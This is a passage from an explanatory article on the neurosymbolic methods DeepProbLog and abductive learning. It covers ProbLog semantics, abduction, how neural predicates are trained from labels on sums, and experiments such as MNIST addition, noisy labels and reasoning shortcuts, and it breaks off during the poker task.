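# DeepProbLog and Abductive Learning: neural networks inside logic programs, and whether they explain their predictions

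## Logic programs, probabilities and abduction before 2018

DeepProbLog and abductive learning are neurosymbolic AI methods that combine neural networks, which are trained on examples, with the explicit symbolic reasoning of logic programs. A group at KU Leuven, with partners in Cardiff and Ghent, introduced DeepProbLog in 2018, and a group at Nanjing University presented abductive learning at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. In both methods, a neural network classifies pieces of the raw input, and a logic program derives the answer from the classes.

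In the usual example, the input is two images of handwritten digits and the answer is their sum. The digit in each image is a *concept*, a simple property that a network can recognise in the input. The sum is the *label*, the final answer that comes with each training example. The *rules* (also called background knowledge or a knowledge base) connect the concepts to the label. Here they are the definition of addition, which a person writes down beforehand. When such a system predicts 8, a person can look up which digits the network found, perhaps a 3 and a 5, and follow the arithmetic. A plain image classifier trained on sums has no comparable intermediate steps to inspect. The digits may still not be a trustworthy explanation, because the training data usually contain the sum but not the individual digits.

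### Facts, rules and proofs

A logic program is a finite set of facts and rules, and Prolog is one of the most widely used languages for writing them. The following program describes a burglar alarm and a neighbour who may telephone when it rings. It is slightly shortened from an example that *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024) uses to introduce the subject.

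```
burglary.
earthquake.
hears_alarm(mary).

alarm :- earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
```

The first three lines are facts. In `hears_alarm(mary)`, `hears_alarm` is a *predicate*, the name of a property or relation, and `mary` is a constant. The last three lines are rules. The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so the final rule says that X calls if there is an alarm and X hears it. Capital letters mark variables, which can stand for anyone, and an expression without variables is *ground*.

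A user runs the program by posing a query, and Prolog works backwards from it. Given `calls(mary)`, Prolog finds a rule whose left-hand side matches and replaces X with `mary`, leaving two smaller goals, `alarm` and `hears_alarm(mary)`. The second is a fact. Two rules can prove `alarm`, and either succeeds because the program lists both an earthquake and a burglary. The query `calls(X)`, with the variable left open, returns X = mary.

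A *proof* is a chain of steps from the facts to the query, and `calls(mary)` has two, one through the burglary and one through the earthquake. Marra and colleagues draw the whole set of proofs as a tree with AND nodes, where every branch must hold, and OR nodes, where one branch is enough. If no proof exists, Prolog returns false, which means only that the query cannot be derived from the program. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that records Adam as Bob's father and contains nothing about Eve. A query about whether Eve is Bob's parent returns false even if she is his mother.

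Logic programs appeal to people who want a machine to give reasons for its answers, largely because a person can check a proof line by line. But a proof can be valid and still give the wrong reason, as it would if it relied on a `burglary` fact that someone had entered by mistake.

### ProbLog and its possible worlds

Plain Prolog cannot express that a fact is probably true. Work on adding probabilities goes back to the early 1990s. Marra and colleagues credit Poole with introducing probabilistic logic programs and Sato with the first algorithm for learning them. Riguzzi, in *MCINTYRE*, dates those contributions to 1993 and 1995, though his list begins with a 1991 language by Dantsin. DeepProbLog is based on a later language, ProbLog, which De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen (2007) tried out on discovering links in biological networks.

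A ProbLog program looks like a Prolog program with numbers on some of its facts. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, keep the three rules of the alarm program, add a second neighbour, and put these numbers on the facts:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
0.5::hears_alarm(mary).
0.4::hears_alarm(john).
```

Each number is the probability that its fact is true, and the facts are independent. The rules have no probabilities and always hold. A *possible world* consists of a choice of true or false for every probabilistic fact, together with whatever the rules derive from the true ones. Four uncertain facts give 2⁴ = 16 worlds. The probability of a world is a product with one factor per fact. A fact with probability p contributes p if it is true in that world and 1 − p if it is false. The world with a burglary and no earthquake, where Mary hears the alarm and John does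 not, has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024.

The *query probability* is then the sum over all worlds in which the query holds:

P(q) = Σ P(w), over every world w that contains q.

ProbLog papers use the name success probability for the same quantity. For `calls(mary)` John's hearing makes no difference, so eight worlds are enough.

| Burglary | Earthquake | Mary hears the alarm | Probability | Does Mary call? |
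|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.36 | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.36 | no |
| no | yes | no | 0.09 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.09 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.04 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 0.04 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.01 | no |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.01 | yes |

The probabilities of the three worlds in which Mary calls add up to 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. A shorter calculation uses the fact that the alarm stays silent only if there is neither a burglary nor an earthquake. This has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so P(calls(mary)) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.14.

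ProbLog defines its probabilities over worlds because worlds are mutually exclusive. Proofs can overlap, so adding their probabilities can count the same world twice. In this example, the burglary proof has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the earthquake proof 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Their sum, 0.15, is too high by 0.01, the probability of the world where both proofs hold. The number of worlds doubles with every additional fact, so a practical system has to compute the sum over worlds without listing them all.

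Only the basic facts have to be independent, and the rules can make derived events dependent. Mary calls with probability 0.14 and John with probability 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.112. If the two calls were independent, the probability of both would be about 0.016. The program gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.056, more than three times as much, because both calls depend on the same alarm.

In the 2007 paper, De Raedt and colleagues gave every clause, including rules, a probability of belonging to a randomly sampled program. Since 2008, only ground facts have had probabilities, as KU Leuven's ProbLog tutorial page, *Semantics of Rules with Probabilities*, explains with coloured balls. Suppose a program has three balls and the line `0.7::red(X) :- ball(X)`. On the old reading, the rule is either in the program or not, so all three balls are red with probability 0.7 and otherwise none is. On the current reading,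 the line is shorthand for a separate chance fact for each ball, so all three are red with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. A rule that should hold only sometimes now needs an uncertain fact among its conditions.

### Choices among exclusive values

Independent yes-or-no facts are awkward for a quantity with several possible values. Suppose an earthquake is absent with probability 0.4, mild with probability 0.4 and severe with probability 0.2. Three independent facts with those numbers would make the earthquake both mild and severe in 8% of cases. ProbLog has a construct for this situation, the *annotated disjunction*, which Riguzzi traces to Vennekens and colleagues in 2004:

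```
0.4::earthquake(none); 0.4::earthquake(mild); 0.2::earthquake(severe).
```

The semicolons separate the options, and exactly one of them is true. The probabilities may also add up to less than one. In the longer journal version of the DeepProbLog paper, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) drop the first option from the line above, and the missing 0.4 becomes the probability that neither remaining option holds. They note that the options exclude one another only within the choice itself, and another rule in the program can still make a second option true.

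An annotated disjunction can have conditions, as rules do. In Riguzzi's example, a person with flu in cold weather sets off an epidemic with probability 0.6, a pandemic with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.1. With two flu patients, each with three possible outcomes, and one uncertain fact about the weather, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 worlds.

The construct is convenient but adds no expressive power, because independent facts can encode it one option at a time. In the earthquake example, the first fact selects "none" with probability 0.4. If it is false, a second fact selects "mild" with probability 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. If that is also false, the earthquake is severe. Multiplying these probabilities gives the original probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

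A neural classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters that turns an input, such as an image, into one score for each class. A *softmax* layer converts the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive numbers that add up to one, using pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)), so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Ordinary training changes the parameters in small steps that raise the probability of the correct class, so it needs examples labelled with the correct class. For a digit image, the softmax gives ten probabilities for ten exclusive values, which could go directly into an annotated disjunction.

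### Abduction

ProbLog computes the probability of a conclusion from the probabilities of facts. Often, though, somebody has observed the conclusion and wants to know which facts explain it. The philosopher Charles Peirce named this kind of inference *abduction*. Deduction infers a result from a rule and a case, induction infers the rule from cases and results, and abduction infers the case from the rule and the result. Peirce thought abduction was a weak form of inference, since "we cannot say that we believe in the truth of the explanation", only that it may be true.

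Kakas, Kowalski and Toni, in *The Role of Abduction in Logic Programming*, an update of the survey *Abductive logic programming* (1992), illustrate the idea with wet shoes:

```
wet(shoes) :- wet(grass).
wet(grass) :- rain.
wet(grass) :- sprinkler.
```

The observation is `wet(shoes)`. Ordinary Prolog would work back from it to `wet(grass)` and then to `rain`, find no fact or rule for `rain`, try `sprinkler`, find none for that either, and fail. An abductive system keeps the unproved goal as a hypothesis and continues the proof. It returns two sets of facts, either of which would explain the wet shoes: it rained last night, or the sprinkler was on.

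An *abductive logic program* makes this exact. It has three parts: background knowledge B, which is an ordinary logic program; a set A of *abducible predicates*, the only ones about which the system may make assumptions; and *integrity constraints* IC, conditions that any acceptable set of assumptions must respect. In the form that Dai, Xu and colleagues, in *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning*, adopt, a set Δ of ground facts with abducible predicates accounts for an observation O if

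- B and Δ together entail O,
- B and Δ together entail IC,
- B and Δ together are consistent.

Limiting explanations to abducible predicates prevents trivial answers. Without this limit, "the grass is wet" would count as an explanation of the wet shoes, though it only traces one effect to another. Kakas and colleagues recommend choosing predicates that are not the conclusion of any rule, because the search then always goes back to something basic. They also prefer minimal sets of assumptions. Rain and the sprinkler together would explain the wet shoes, but either alone is enough.

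Integrity constraints come from databases, where they block updates that would leave the data in an impossible state. In their 2018 version of the example, Dai and colleagues add the constraint that rain and sprinkler cannot both be true, which rules out explanations that use both. Views differ on whether the knowledge base only has to be consistent with such constraints or has to meet the stronger condition, used in the definition above, that they follow from it.

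None of this determines whether to choose the rain or the sprinkler, but more evidence could, such as a report of a dry night. Kakas and colleagues review several ways to choose between accounts, such as testing a fact on which they disagree, and treat the choice as an important problem in its own right. Finding the candidate accounts is itself NP-hard, even for quite simple propositional programs, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the program. The literature calls each set Δ an explanation, but a set can meet all three conditions and still be false.

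Probabilities help rank explanations. Suppose that Mary has called. Only three of the eight worlds in the table remain, and dividing the probability of each by 0.14 makes them add up to one again. The world with only an earthquake then has probability 0.64, the world with only a burglary 0.29, and the world with both 0.07. An abductive program with the same rules would list the burglary and the earthquake as possible explanations without ranking them. The two traditions have been close from early on, and Poole's 1993 language was called Probabilistic Horn Abduction. The ranking is only as good as the probabilities given to the facts, and a person made those up in the alarm program.

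### Symbols that nobody had labelled

All the methods described so far need symbolic input. Somebody has to tell the program that there is a person `mary`, or that an image shows a 3. Kakas and colleagues already count vision among the uses of abduction, with the objects in a scene as hypotheses and partial descriptions of them as observations, but those descriptions must also be symbolic. Dai and colleagues object that probabilistic logic programs, too, usually need a separate step to turn raw data into logical facts.

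Neural networks can do that step very well. But Manhaeve and colleagues argued in 2019 that the networks needed large amounts of the right data, that they offered "neither justifications nor explanations", and that a domain expert could neither understand nor modify them. For example, a network can learn to map images of two digits directly to one of the 19 possible sums. But the definition of addition can't be written into it, and a network built for those 19 sums can't add longer numbers.

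When the digits are labelled, one can train a digit classifier first and pass its output to a logic program. DeepProbLog and Abductive Learning address the harder case, in which the only labels are for the final output of the rules. In DeepProbLog's addition task, for example, the only training labels are the sums of pairs of digits. Dai and colleagues describe a circular dependency in which the reasoning needs correct facts to reach the right output, but the network that supplies those facts can't be trained without the right output of reasoning. In their setting, some of the rules are also missing.

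DeepProbLog (2018) uses neural networks to supply the facts of a logic program, and abductive learning (2019) uses logic to correct a network's labels. Both start with little information about what the network should output for each image. For example, if two images of digits are labelled only with their sum, a label of 8 is compatible with nine ordered pairs, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0, and the training data do not record which pair was in the images.

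## DeepProbLog (2018), where neural networks supply the facts of a logic program

In ProbLog, the probabilities of uncertain facts are numbers written in the program. DeepProbLog lets a neural network calculate some of them from raw input, such as an image or a sentence, and leaves the rest of the language unchanged. Manhaeve and colleagues introduced it in 2018 with six experiments. Their extended 2019 paper, later published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as *Neural probabilistic logic programming in DeepProbLog* (2021), has nine experiments, four of them new. In three of the new experiments, some training runs produced networks that had learned the wrong concepts.

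### The neural predicate

The whole program for adding two handwritten digits takes two lines.

```
nn(m_digit, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image,D).
addition(Image1,Image2,Sum) :- digit(Image1,D1), digit(Image2,D2), Sum is D1+D2.
```

The second line is an ordinary rule: two images add up to Sum if the first shows the digit D1, the second shows D2, and Sum equals D1 + D2. The first line is new. It is a *neural annotated disjunction*, and its general form is

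nn(m, I, O, d) :: r(I, O)

Here m identifies a neural network together with its trainable parameters, I is the list of inputs, O is a variable for the output, d lists the values that the output can take, and r is the *neural predicate*, the predicate whose probabilities come from the network. For a particular image `a`, the line expands into a choice among ten options:

```
nn(m_digit,[a],0)::digit(a,0); ... ; nn(m_digit,[a],9)::digit(a,9).
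```

Each `nn` term stands for the probability the network gives to one digit. Running the network on the image replaces the ten terms with ten numbers, and the result is an ordinary annotated disjunction, like the one for the severity of an earthquake. The 2018 definition also allows conditions after the choice, so that the choice applies only when other facts hold.

A *neural fact*, written nn(m, I) :: r(I), represents a yes-or-no prediction, with the network's single output giving the probability that r(I) is true. Manhaeve and colleagues give the example of a network that measures whether two images are similar. A second output for "not similar" would be redundant, because the two probabilities add up to one.

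A DeepProbLog program consists of probabilistic facts, neural annotated disjunctions, neural facts, and rules. It has the same meaning as the ProbLog program produced by running the networks and replacing the `nn` terms with their outputs. The networks can have any internal design as long as their outputs form a probability distribution, which a softmax layer guarantees. DeepProbLog keeps ProbLog's independence assumption, so given the two images, the program treats their digits as independent choices.

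DeepProbLog only partly keeps Prolog's ability to leave any argument of a predicate unknown. In Prolog, the same rules can find who calls or check whether Mary does, but a neural network only runs from its input to its output. *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (Hinnerichs, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a query that supplies an image of a 3 and the sum 7 and leaves the second image unknown. DeepProbLog can work out that the missing digit must be 4, but it then fails at `digit(?,4)` because it can't produce an image of a 4. Hinnerichs and colleagues get around this by giving each digit a learned prototype from which the system can generate images.

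### From a query to a probability

Suppose image `a` shows a 0, image `b` shows a 1, and a user enters the query `addition(a,b,1)`. DeepProbLog has to find the probability that the two digits add up to 1.

It starts by *grounding* the program, which means replacing variables with the particular images and values that could matter to the query. As in Prolog, this works backwards from the query. No digit above 1 can be part of a sum of 1, so only a small program remains:

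```
nn(m_digit,[a],0)::digit(a,0); nn(m_digit,[a],1)::digit(a,1).
nn(m_digit,[b],0)::digit(b,0); nn(m_digit,[b],1)::digit(b,1).
addition(a,b,1) :- digit(a,0), digit(b,1).
addition(a,b,1) :- digit(a,1), digit(b,0).
```

The next step is the *forward pass*, in which the network processes both images. It is the only step that ProbLog lacks. In Manhaeve and colleagues' example, the network gives image `a` a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For image `b`, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. Neither pair adds up to one because the network also gives some probability to the digits from 2 to 9, which grounding has removed.

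The system then turns the ground rules into a single formula of propositional logic, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

addition(a,b,1) ↔ (digit(a,0) ∧ digit(b,1)) ∨ (digit(a,1) ∧ digit(b,0))

Multiplying at every "and" and adding at every "or" gives the right answer for this formula because the two alternatives exclude each other, since an image cannot show both a 0 and a 1. This method gives the wrong answer when the alternatives can overlap, as the burglary and the earthquake can in the alarm program.

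DeepProbLog avoids such errors by *compiling* the formula into a sentential decision diagram, an equivalent graph of "and" and "or" nodes in which the branches of an "or" are mutually exclusive and the branches of an "and" share no facts. For example, the alarm formula can be written as "an earthquake, or no earthquake but a burglary", which gives the correct probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

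In the last step, the system puts the probabilities at the leaves of the diagram and replaces each "or" with an addition and each "and" with a multiplication. This produces an *arithmetic circuit*, and evaluating it from the bottom up gives the query probability:

P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

The 0.48 is for the correct reading of the images, and the 0.02 is for the reading with the digits swapped. The query probability combines the two. To predict a sum instead of checking one, a user leaves the third argument open and takes the most probable answer.

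The circuit depends on the requested sum but not on what the images look like. For single-digit addition there are only 19 different circuits, which DeepProbLog can build once and reuse with new network outputs. Building circuits for larger problems takes much more computation.

### How a label on the sum trains the digit network

For training, DeepProbLog needs pairs (q, p) of a query and the probability that it ought to have. In the addition task, every training example is a true statement such as "these two images add up to 1", so the desired probability is always 1. Training then minimises the average of the loss

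L = −log P(q)

over all examples. The loss is zero if the program gives the query probability 1, and it grows as the probability falls. At P(q) = 0.50 it is about 0.69.

There are no digit labels to train the network on directly, but the circuit shows how the query probability depends on each of its outputs. Write a₀ and a₁ for the probabilities that image `a` shows a 0 or a 1, and b₀ and b₁ for the same probabilities for image `b`. Then P = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, and differentiating gives four values:

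| Network output | Current value | Derivative of P |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ (image a shows 0) | 0.8 | b₁ = 0.6 |
| a₁ (image a shows 1) | 0.1 | b₀ = 0.2 |
| b₀ (image b shows 0) | 0.2 | a₁ = 0.1 |
| b₁ (image b shows 1) | 0.6 | a₀ = 0.8 |

The derivative for a₀ is 0.6 because reading image `a` as a 0 helps only to the extent that image `b` looks like a 1. The other 16 outputs, for digits 2 to 9, have derivative zero.

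No one has to work out these derivatives by hand for each program. DeepProbLog gets them from the same circuit by changing what the circuit adds and multiplies. A *semiring* is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the basic laws of arithmetic, and an earlier extension called aProbLog can evaluate a circuit over any commutative semiring. The *gradient semiring* uses pairs. The first element of a pair is a probability, and the second is the list of its derivatives with respect to all the learnable probabilities. The operations are

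(p, u) ⊕ (q, v) = (p + q, u + v)

(p, u) ⊗ (q, v) = (pq, qu + pv)

The second elements follow the sum and product rules of calculus. A leaf with a learnable probability starts with a 1 in its own place in the list and 0 everywhere else, and a leaf with a fixed probability starts with all zeros. If a fact has the pair (p, u), its negation has (1 − p, −u).

With the derivatives in the order a₀, a₁, b₀, b₁, the correct reading of the images contributes

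(0.8, [1, 0, 0, 0]) ⊗ (0.6, [0, 0, 0, 1]) = (0.48, [0.6, 0, 0, 0.8])

and the reversed reading contributes (0.02, [0, 0.2, 0.1, 0]). Their sum is (0.50, [0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8]), so a single pass through the circuit yields the probability and all four derivatives.

The network's outputs are not free parameters, though. They depend on thousands of internal weights that do not appear in the logic program. The chain rule makes the connection. For a weight θ in the network, with outputs pᵢ,

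dL/dθ = ∂L/∂P(q) × Σᵢ ∂P(q)/∂pᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂θ

The first factor comes from the loss and equals −1/0.50 = −2 here. The derivatives ∂P(q)/∂pᵢ come from the circuit, and ∂pᵢ/∂θ comes from standard backpropagation through the network. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the neural predicate as an interface between the logic program and the network, each of which is a black box to the other. In the addition task, the same network classifies both images, so the gradient for its weights is the sum of the two images' contributions.

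The effect is easier to see in the scores that go into the softmax. The derivative of the loss with respect to each digit's score is the network's current probability for that digit minus its probability given the label. Given the label 1, the two compatible assignments have probabilities 0.48/0.50 = 0.96 and 0.02/0.50 = 0.04. For image `a`, the derivative is 0.8 − 0.96 = −0.16 for the digit 0 and 0.1 − 0.04 = +0.06 for the digit 1. Training moves against the derivative, so it raises the score for 0 and lowers the scores for 1 and for all the larger digits, which the label rules out.

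The sum acts like a soft label on each digit, and the network's current predictions largely determine that label. If the network had initially confused 0 and 1, this example would have strengthened the confusion. Other examples are needed to correct the error, such as a sum of 0, which only two zeros can produce.

DeepProbLog can also learn ordinary probabilities in the program while it trains the network. In an example from the 2018 paper, a player flips two coins, draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. A network classifies images of the coins, and the program has to learn the share of red balls, with only wins and losses as labels. If the network gives the first coin a 0.9 chance of heads and the second 0.2, and half the balls are red, the probability of winning is 0.96. Its derivatives are 0.4 for heads on the first coin, 0.05 for heads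 on the second, and 0.08 for a red ball. A win therefore mostly strengthens the prediction of heads on the first coin, which the network already favored. Gradient descent updates the urn's probabilities directly, so the system has to rescale them to add up to one after each step, whereas the softmax does this automatically for the network's outputs.

The current DeepProbLog package runs in Python with the deep-learning library PyTorch. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025) implemented the same tasks in DeepProbLog and two similar systems. They report that DeepProbLog users have to write their own code to turn raw data into queries, and that the system cannot handle several queries at once. One task had two conditions with separate true-or-false labels, so they had to join the conditions into a single query and lost the separate supervision for each.

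### Digit addition with few examples and with wrong labels

The first experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In the single-digit task, T1, Manhaeve and colleagues compare DeepProbLog with a convolutional network, the usual type of network for images. This network has one output class for each of the 19 sums. In T2, each number has two digits, so an example contains four images and the convolutional network needs 199 output classes.

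The table gives the percentage of correct sums on test images, with the spread reported for each figure.

| Task | Training examples | DeepProbLog | Convolutional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, single digits | 30,000 | 97.20 ± 0.45 | 93.46 ± 0.49 |
| T1, single digits | 3,000 | 92.18 ± 1.57 | 78.32 ± 2.14 |
| T1, single digits | 300 | 67.19 ± 25.05 | 23.64 ± 1.75 |
| T2, two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 95.16 ± 1.70 | 60.85 ± 9.77 |
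| T2, two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 87.21 ± 1.92 | 1.34 ± 0.53 |
| T2, two-digit numbers | 150 | 72.73 ± 3.03 | 0.80 ± 0.14 |

With plenty of data, the advantage on single digits is under four percentage points. It grows as the data shrink, which Manhaeve and colleagues attribute to the baseline having to learn 100 combinations of digits, while the neural predicate only has to tell ten digits apart. The comparison favours DeepProbLog in one respect, because its program contains the definition of addition and the baseline has to infer addition from examples, although the method is meant to make use of such definitions. The result for 300 examples needs more caution, because a spread of 25 points around an average of 67% means that some runs did far worse than others.

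T2 needs only a small change to the program. A new predicate goes through a list of images and builds up the number, multiplying the running total by ten before adding each new digit:

```
number([],Total,Total).
number([Image|Rest],SoFar,Total) :-
    digit(Image,D), Next is 10*SoFar+D, number(Rest,Next,Total).
```

The neural predicate `digit` is the same in T1 and T2, which allows a direct test of whether the network has learned something reusable. Manhaeve and colleagues took the network from T1, which had only seen sums of single digits, and put it into the T2 program without further training. It got 93.36% of the sums right, not significantly different from the network trained on T2. If the network had learned to recognise digits, one would expect about this result. A two-digit sum requires four correct digits and a single-digit sum requires two, so the expected accuracy is roughly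 the square of the single-digit accuracy, and 0.972² is about 0.945. In the 2018 version, the test numbers had three digits, and the model transferred to them too. KU Leuven's page about the system credits the logic with making the network learn individual digits, and for addition the transfer result supports this.

Later results depend heavily on training time. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.98% accuracy for DeepProbLog on sums of two-digit numbers with a short training time, and DeepProbLog ran out of time on three-digit numbers. The paper also tests both methods on photographs of leaves. A network predicts each leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a fixed decision tree derives one of 11 species from them. DeepProbLog identified 43% of the leaves and the paper's own method 81%. Both methods compute the query probability exactly, so the difference probably comes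 from the training set-up, not the reasoning.

T4 returns to single-digit sums but replaces a fraction of the training labels with random numbers from 0 to 18. A person can describe this kind of error in the program:

```
t(0.2)::noisy.
addition(Image1,Image2,Sum) :- noisy, uniform(Image1,Image2,Sum).
addition(Image1,Image2,Sum) :-
    \+noisy, digit(Image1,D1), digit(Image2,D2), Sum is D1+D2.
```

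The `t` marks a probability that training adjusts, starting from 0.2. `\+` means "not", and `uniform` gives each of the 19 sums the same probability. The system therefore also learns the fraction of noisy labels.

| Fraction of random labels | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, % correct | 93.46 | 87.85 | 82.49 | 52.67 | 8.79 | 5.87 |
| DeepProbLog, % correct | 97.20 | 95.78 | 94.50 | 92.90 | 46.42 | 0.88 |
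| DeepProbLog with noise rule, % correct | 96.64 | 95.96 | 95.58 | 94.12 | 73.22 | 2.92 |
| Fraction learned by the noise rule | 0.000 | 0.212 | 0.415 | 0.618 | 0.803 | 0.985 |

Up to 60% noise, the original two-line program is almost as good as the one with the noise rule, and the extra rule matters mainly at 80%. The rule helps by shrinking the gradients that wrong labels produce. Suppose the network is fairly sure of both digits, but their label is wrong, and the network gives that label a probability of only 0.001. With the noise rule, the query probability is 0.2/19 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.0113, and 93% of that comes from the possibility of noise. The gradient reaching the digit network is then only about 7% as large as it would be without the rule.

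Manhaeve and colleagues conclude that the model can recognise which examples have noisy labels. They report that it learns the overall fraction of noisy labels very accurately. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't directly measure how many individual labels the model sorted correctly.

### Programs with holes

In the next three tasks, a person writes most of an algorithm, and neural networks learn the remaining decisions from examples of the whole program's input and output. This setup follows work by Bošnjak and colleagues on differentiable Forth, a version of the Forth programming language in which the missing parts of a program can be learned by gradient descent. The inputs are numbers or text, so the tasks don't require image recognition.

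T5 is column addition, working from right to left with a carry. The program moves through the columns, and two networks learn which digit to write down and which carry to pass on. After training on numbers of two, four or eight digits, DeepProbLog added 64-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, as did Differentiable Forth.

The systems differed on T6, where the program contains the bubble sort algorithm and a network decides whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. Both sorted 100% of the test lists after training on lists of two or three numbers. With training lists of four numbers, differentiable Forth sorted 49% of test lists of length 8 and 21% of those of length 64, because of computational problems with long program runs. DeepProbLog stayed at 100% with training lists of up to six numbers, the longest tried, and was faster. Learning when to swap is more impressive here than learning a plain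 comparison of numbers would be, because nobody labelled the individual swaps.

T7 uses short arithmetic problems in English with three numbers each, such as one in which Robert has 12 books and the question is how many he has now. Four networks choose an order for the numbers, a first operation, whether to swap the intermediate result with the remaining number, and a second operation, which gives 6 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 192 combinations. DeepProbLog solved up to 96.5% of the problems, about as many as differentiable Forth. This accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between different steps that give the same answer. For 12, 3 and 1, for example, both 12 − 3 + 1 and 12 − (3 − 1) give the correct answer, 10. These two calculations are equivalent for any numbers, but training on final answers doesn't guarantee that the learned steps will be equivalent to the correct ones.

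Manhaeve and colleagues call these tasks program induction, though the induction is modest because a person supplies the loops, the recursion and the list of possible operations.

### Runs that learned the wrong concepts

T3 looks almost the same as T1. The only difference is that the sum is also an image, so an example consists of three images such as a 3, a 5 and an 8, and the rule applies the digit network to all of them:

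```
addition(Image1,Image2,Image3) :-
    digit(Image1,D1), digit(Image2,D2), digit(Image3,D3), D3 is D1+D2.
```

Without further measures, the network quickly learned to output 0 for every image. Since 0 + 0 = 0, this satisfies the rule in every training example, so the query probability is 1 and the loss is zero. A perfect digit classifier would have the same loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor it. The numerical labels in T1 rule out this solution, because a network that outputs 0 for every image gives a label of 8 a probability of zero.

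For this task, the only consistent mistake the rule allows is reading every digit as 0. Suppose the network assigns the value f(d) to all images of the digit d. The rule requires f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all sums up to 9, so f(0) = 0, f(2) is twice f(1), and so on up to f(9) = 9 × f(1). No output can be larger than 9, so f(1) is either 1, which makes every digit right, or 0, which makes every output 0.

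To prevent the collapse, Manhaeve and colleagues add a penalty to the loss. They average the network's output probabilities over a small batch of training examples and calculate

penalty = 1 − H(average output)

H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, with logarithms to base 10 because there are ten digits. If the average output puts all its probability on 0, the entropy is 0 and the penalty is 1. If it gives all ten digits equal probability, the entropy is 1 and the penalty is 0. The penalty is multiplied by a weight λ and added to the loss. At λ = 2 the network still collapsed. At λ = 4 some runs found the correct digits, and at λ = 8 all of them did. The penalty is only needed at the beginning of training and can be dropped once the network has learned enough.

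The remedy works well here because an even spread of digits rules out the one wrong solution. However, it assumes that the classes are about equally common, which the rules do not state. The comparison of weights also relied on accuracy for individual digits, which a user without digit labels could not measure.

The 2018 paper reported no such trouble with its own task combining images and chance, which turned out to be easier than the coin and card tasks of 2019. The player flips a coin and draws a ball from each of two urns, and wins if the balls have the same colour or if the coin shows heads and at least one ball is red. After five passes through 256 examples, the system got every test game right, both networks classified correctly, and the learned probabilities matched the training data.

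In T8, each example is a synthetic image with two different coins, and the label is either "same" or "different". Two separate networks receive the full image, and the program compares their outputs:

```
coins(X,Comparison) :- coin1(X,C1), coin2(X,C2), compare(C1,C2,Comparison).
```

The networks have to divide the coins between them and learn to recognise heads and tails. The label doesn't determine which network takes which coin, and both networks could swap "heads" and "tails" without changing the result. Four solutions therefore fit the labels equally well, but the programmer intended only one of them.

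Manhaeve and colleagues ran the experiment 100 times, then repeated it with some extra examples that also specified which side one of the coins showed.

| Examples with an extra coin label | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the intended solution | 11% | 40% | 92% | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Runs with another solution | 33% | 21% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with no solution | 56% | 39% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

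Without extra labels, 44 of the 100 runs found a solution, and 11 of those 44 found the intended one, which is exactly the one in four expected by chance. The other 33 compared the coins correctly but used concepts that did not mean what their names in the program suggest. Such cases are now called *reasoning shortcuts*. Training in this experiment also used the entropy penalty, with a weight of 0.25, but the penalty cannot help choose among the four solutions because swapping the names "heads" and "tails" leaves the spread of the outputs just as even.

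The 56 runs without any solution are a different problem. Part of the reason may be visible in the formula. If h₁ and h₂ are the probabilities of heads from the two networks, then

P(same) = h₁h₂ + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)

and the derivative with respect to h₁ is 2h₂ − 1. An undecided second network has h₂ = 0.5, which makes this zero, so the first network learns nothing until the second begins to commit itself. The same holds the other way round.

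Ten examples with a label for one coin were enough to make 92% of runs reach the intended solution. The share of failed runs also fell from 56% to 7%, so the extra labels helped training get started as well as find the right meaning. Ten labels take little work to provide for two coins with two sides each, but the experiment does not show how many a task with more concepts would need.

T9, the poker task, combines all the difficulties. Two players receive two cards each, and one shared card is hidden from the system. The deck contains only jacks, queens, kings and aces, and suits do not count. Each example consists of images of the four visible cards and the probability that the first player wins, loses or draws, such as a 0.8 chance of losing. From these examples, the system must learn to recognise the cards and how often each rank comes up as the shared card. Manhaeve and colleagues specified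 the shared card in 10% of the examples to make training more reliable, and again used the entropy penalty.

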